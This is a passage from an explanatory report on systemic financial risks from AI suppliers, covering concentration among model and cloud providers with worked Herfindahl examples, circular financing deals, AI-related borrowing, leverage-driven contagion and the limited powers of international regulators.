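A high score on one criterion doesn't by itself make a supplier dangerous. If every bank in a country used the same chatbot to draft marketing emails, concentration would be extreme, but an outage would do little harm. If the banks instead all relied on one company to screen payments for fraud, and needed six months to replace it, an outage could delay payments across the country.

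The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents already collected data on the use of AI, but usually through occasional, voluntary surveys of firms that generally did not include the AI suppliers. A supervisor therefore learns about a supplier from its customers, who may know little about which other companies the supplier relies on.

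Some of the best public data come from Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority surveys of financial firms in Britain. Outside suppliers provided 33% of the firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most popular model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud use. But firms rated only about 16% of externally supplied uses as highly material. Dependence was rising quickly, though mostly in work that banks could do without. These figures are two years old, so they are weak evidence of current conditions.

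The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices all changed during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that some investors already relied on one company's product when they traded, but it does not show that an outage could threaten the financial system.

Using more suppliers is not always safer. The Board notes that a bank with too many may struggle to manage its own systems. A large cloud company may have better security than the bank could afford, so moving everything back to the bank's own computers could make outages more likely.

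### Three model providers on two clouds

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large companies, whose failure would affect the most customers.

Suppose that a country's banks buy all their AI services from three model providers. Provider A has 50% of the business, B has 30% and C has 20%. The index for models is

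50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A and B both run their models on the first of two clouds, and C uses the second. The first cloud therefore carries 80% of the banks' AI services, and the index for clouds is

80² + 20² = 6,400 + 400 = 6,800.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for models but only 1.5 for clouds. A supervisor who asked banks only which models they used would miss the greater concentration among clouds. A bank that used A and kept B as a backup would miss it too, because an outage at the first cloud would stop both.

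If A moved half its work to the second cloud, the clouds' shares would become 55% and 45%, and the index would fall to 5,050. This would reduce the damage from an outage at the first cloud, but A's customers there might still lose service because the second cloud might have no spare capacity for them.

The index also doesn't measure how soon a supplier's failure would affect its customers. If both cloud providers bought all their chips from one designer, that layer would score 10,000, yet the chips already installed would keep working if the designer went bankrupt. This is a good reason for the Board to consider criticality and substitutability as well as market shares.

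### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer, which then spends it on the supplier's products. Jackson and Hogg list many recent deals between companies at different steps of the AI supply chain, and several have this feature:

- Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.
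- AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, agreed to supply chips to OpenAI and gave it an option to acquire 10% of AMD's shares.
- Nvidia invested in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and also promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell until 2032.
- Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business as its primary training partner.

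In a simplified, invented example, a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the designer's chips. The designer reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has yet paid for an AI service. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the designer has spent a net $3 billion in cash and owns part of the developer. The investment may turn out very well if the developer finds enough paying users, but otherwise the designer loses both the value of its stake and a major customer at the same time.

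Both sides have ordinary commercial reasons for these deals. A developer gets scarce chips without raising all the money itself, and a supplier can plan production around a firm order. Jackson and Hogg accept that partnerships can speed up innovation, but warn that a powerful supplier could use them to shut out rivals.

A supply contract can tie one company's finances to another's growth even without an investment. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in mid-2026, according to figures the UN Panel took from the research group Epoch AI. The payments may vary from year to year and OpenAI's revenue is rising quickly, but Oracle is relying on OpenAI's future growth.

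### The spending and borrowing of 2026

The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The UN Panel reported a higher projection of $770 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, about five times what they spent in 2023. These totals cover all capital spending, including some unrelated to AI.

Leading AI developers' revenues have grown even faster, from about $2 billion a year in 2023 to more than $70 billion, but they are still less than a tenth of the projected investment. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because data centres last for several years and the cloud companies also earn money from other customers.

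The most recent major assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The committee credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but it is concerned that trouble in one market is more likely to spread to another because so many kinds of lender and investor now finance AI.

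The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chip manufacturers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects the industry's borrowing needs to grow again in 2027.

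Bonds are easier to count than the other borrowing behind AI. A technology company can also arrange for a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, to borrow the money and build a data centre. The company then signs a long lease or guarantees the debt. The loan may not appear among the company's own debts, but the company still has to pay the rent or honour the guarantee if AI earns less than expected. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

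Borrowing on this scale can affect people who have no connection with AI. The Bank thinks it may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide, which makes mortgages, business loans and government debt more expensive.

### How a fall in AI shares could spread

A fall in AI share prices would hurt shareholders first. The damage could spread because some investors buy shares with borrowed money and because AI companies need to keep raising more money.

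1. Investors lower their forecasts of AI revenue, and the shares fall.
2. Funds that have borrowed against their investments must reduce their debts. They sell whatever they can sell quickly, including government bonds.
3. Bond prices fall, which raises borrowing costs for governments and companies. The banks that lend to the funds may also lose money.
4. AI companies find it harder to refinance their debts and cut their orders. Suppliers that invested in those companies lose sales and the value of their stakes.

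The second step can make the sales much larger than the original loss. For example, a hedge fund might have $10 billion of capital from its investors and $40 billion of loans, invested in $10 billion of AI shares and $40 billion of government bonds. Its assets are then five times its capital. If the shares fall by 30%, the fund loses $3 billion, which leaves it with $7 billion of capital and $47 billion of assets. To get back to five times its capital, it has to reduce its assets to $35 billion by selling $12 billion, four times what it lost.

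In November, companies in the Nasdaq composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a week, though prices later partly recovered. The Bank found that some hedge funds had amplified recent market movements by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited and the British financial system held up.

The Bank worries more about a severe fall that coincides with other problems. Government debt is high, and the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices and interest rates. Hedge funds have already contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs by selling bonds to reduce their debts. That rise had little effect on British bonds, so it is better evidence for the Bank's account of how selling starts than for its warning about how far the damage could spread.

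### Reasons for less concern

Concentration can reflect success as well as market power. Chip factories and data centres have enormous fixed costs, so a few large producers may be able to supply computing power more cheaply than many small ones. Jackson and Hogg add that high profits can reward costly research, and that the hope of earning them encourages further innovation.

Competition among models is also strong. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Eight developers now offer the best model at some price point, up from two about three years ago, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months.

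Models with published weights give banks another way to avoid dependence. A bank can run one on its own computers, so the developer cannot cut off its access. Smaller language models make this more practical because they need much less computing power.

These developments help most at the model layer. A bank that runs an open model still needs chips, and one that rents computing power to run it may use the same cloud provider as many other firms. The FSB found only modest signs of growing competition in AI chips in 2025. Some new cloud companies, including CoreWeave, depend on Nvidia for investment as well as chips. Lower prices do not always reduce bills, because AI agents use far more computing per task than ordinary chatbots.

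One argument against the financial worries is that much of the spending comes from some of the world's most profitable companies, which can absorb losses that would bankrupt a start-up. The $305 billion of bonds would cover less than half of either estimate of this year's investment, even if none of the money went to repay older debts. Profits have presumably paid for much of the rest, but leases and special purpose vehicles have paid for some of it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much.

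A wave of defaults among the largest companies therefore seems unlikely in the near future. Smaller data-centre operators and their lenders seem more exposed, because a profitable company can protect itself by cancelling expansion plans that those firms depend on.

### What international bodies can do

No international body can order Nvidia to stop investing in its customers or make a cloud company keep spare capacity for emergencies. The FSB's decisions are not binding, whether they concern AI suppliers or the cyber risks in its August 2026 letter to the G20. The IMF, BIS, OECD and UN Panel can inform governments but can't give these companies orders.

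National authorities have stronger powers, but each covers only part of the problem. Competition authorities can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position. Jackson and Hogg found that these authorities had taken little action over AI infrastructure by late 2025, and that many partnerships and minority stakes may be too small to require a merger review. The OECD warns that if governments wait too long, a few companies may become so entrenched that remedies are hard to apply.

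Financial supervisors can question banks about their suppliers and their loans to AI companies. The Bank of England can do this in Britain, but it has no authority over how much an American technology company borrows. Information about the whole chain of suppliers, borrowers and lenders therefore has to come from many authorities, and the FSB wants them to share more data and move towards common definitions.

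In April 2025 the Board published a standard format for reporting cyber incidents and other operational failures. If banks in several countries used it to report the same cloud outage, their supervisors could recognise the shared cause more quickly. Each country decides whether to require it.
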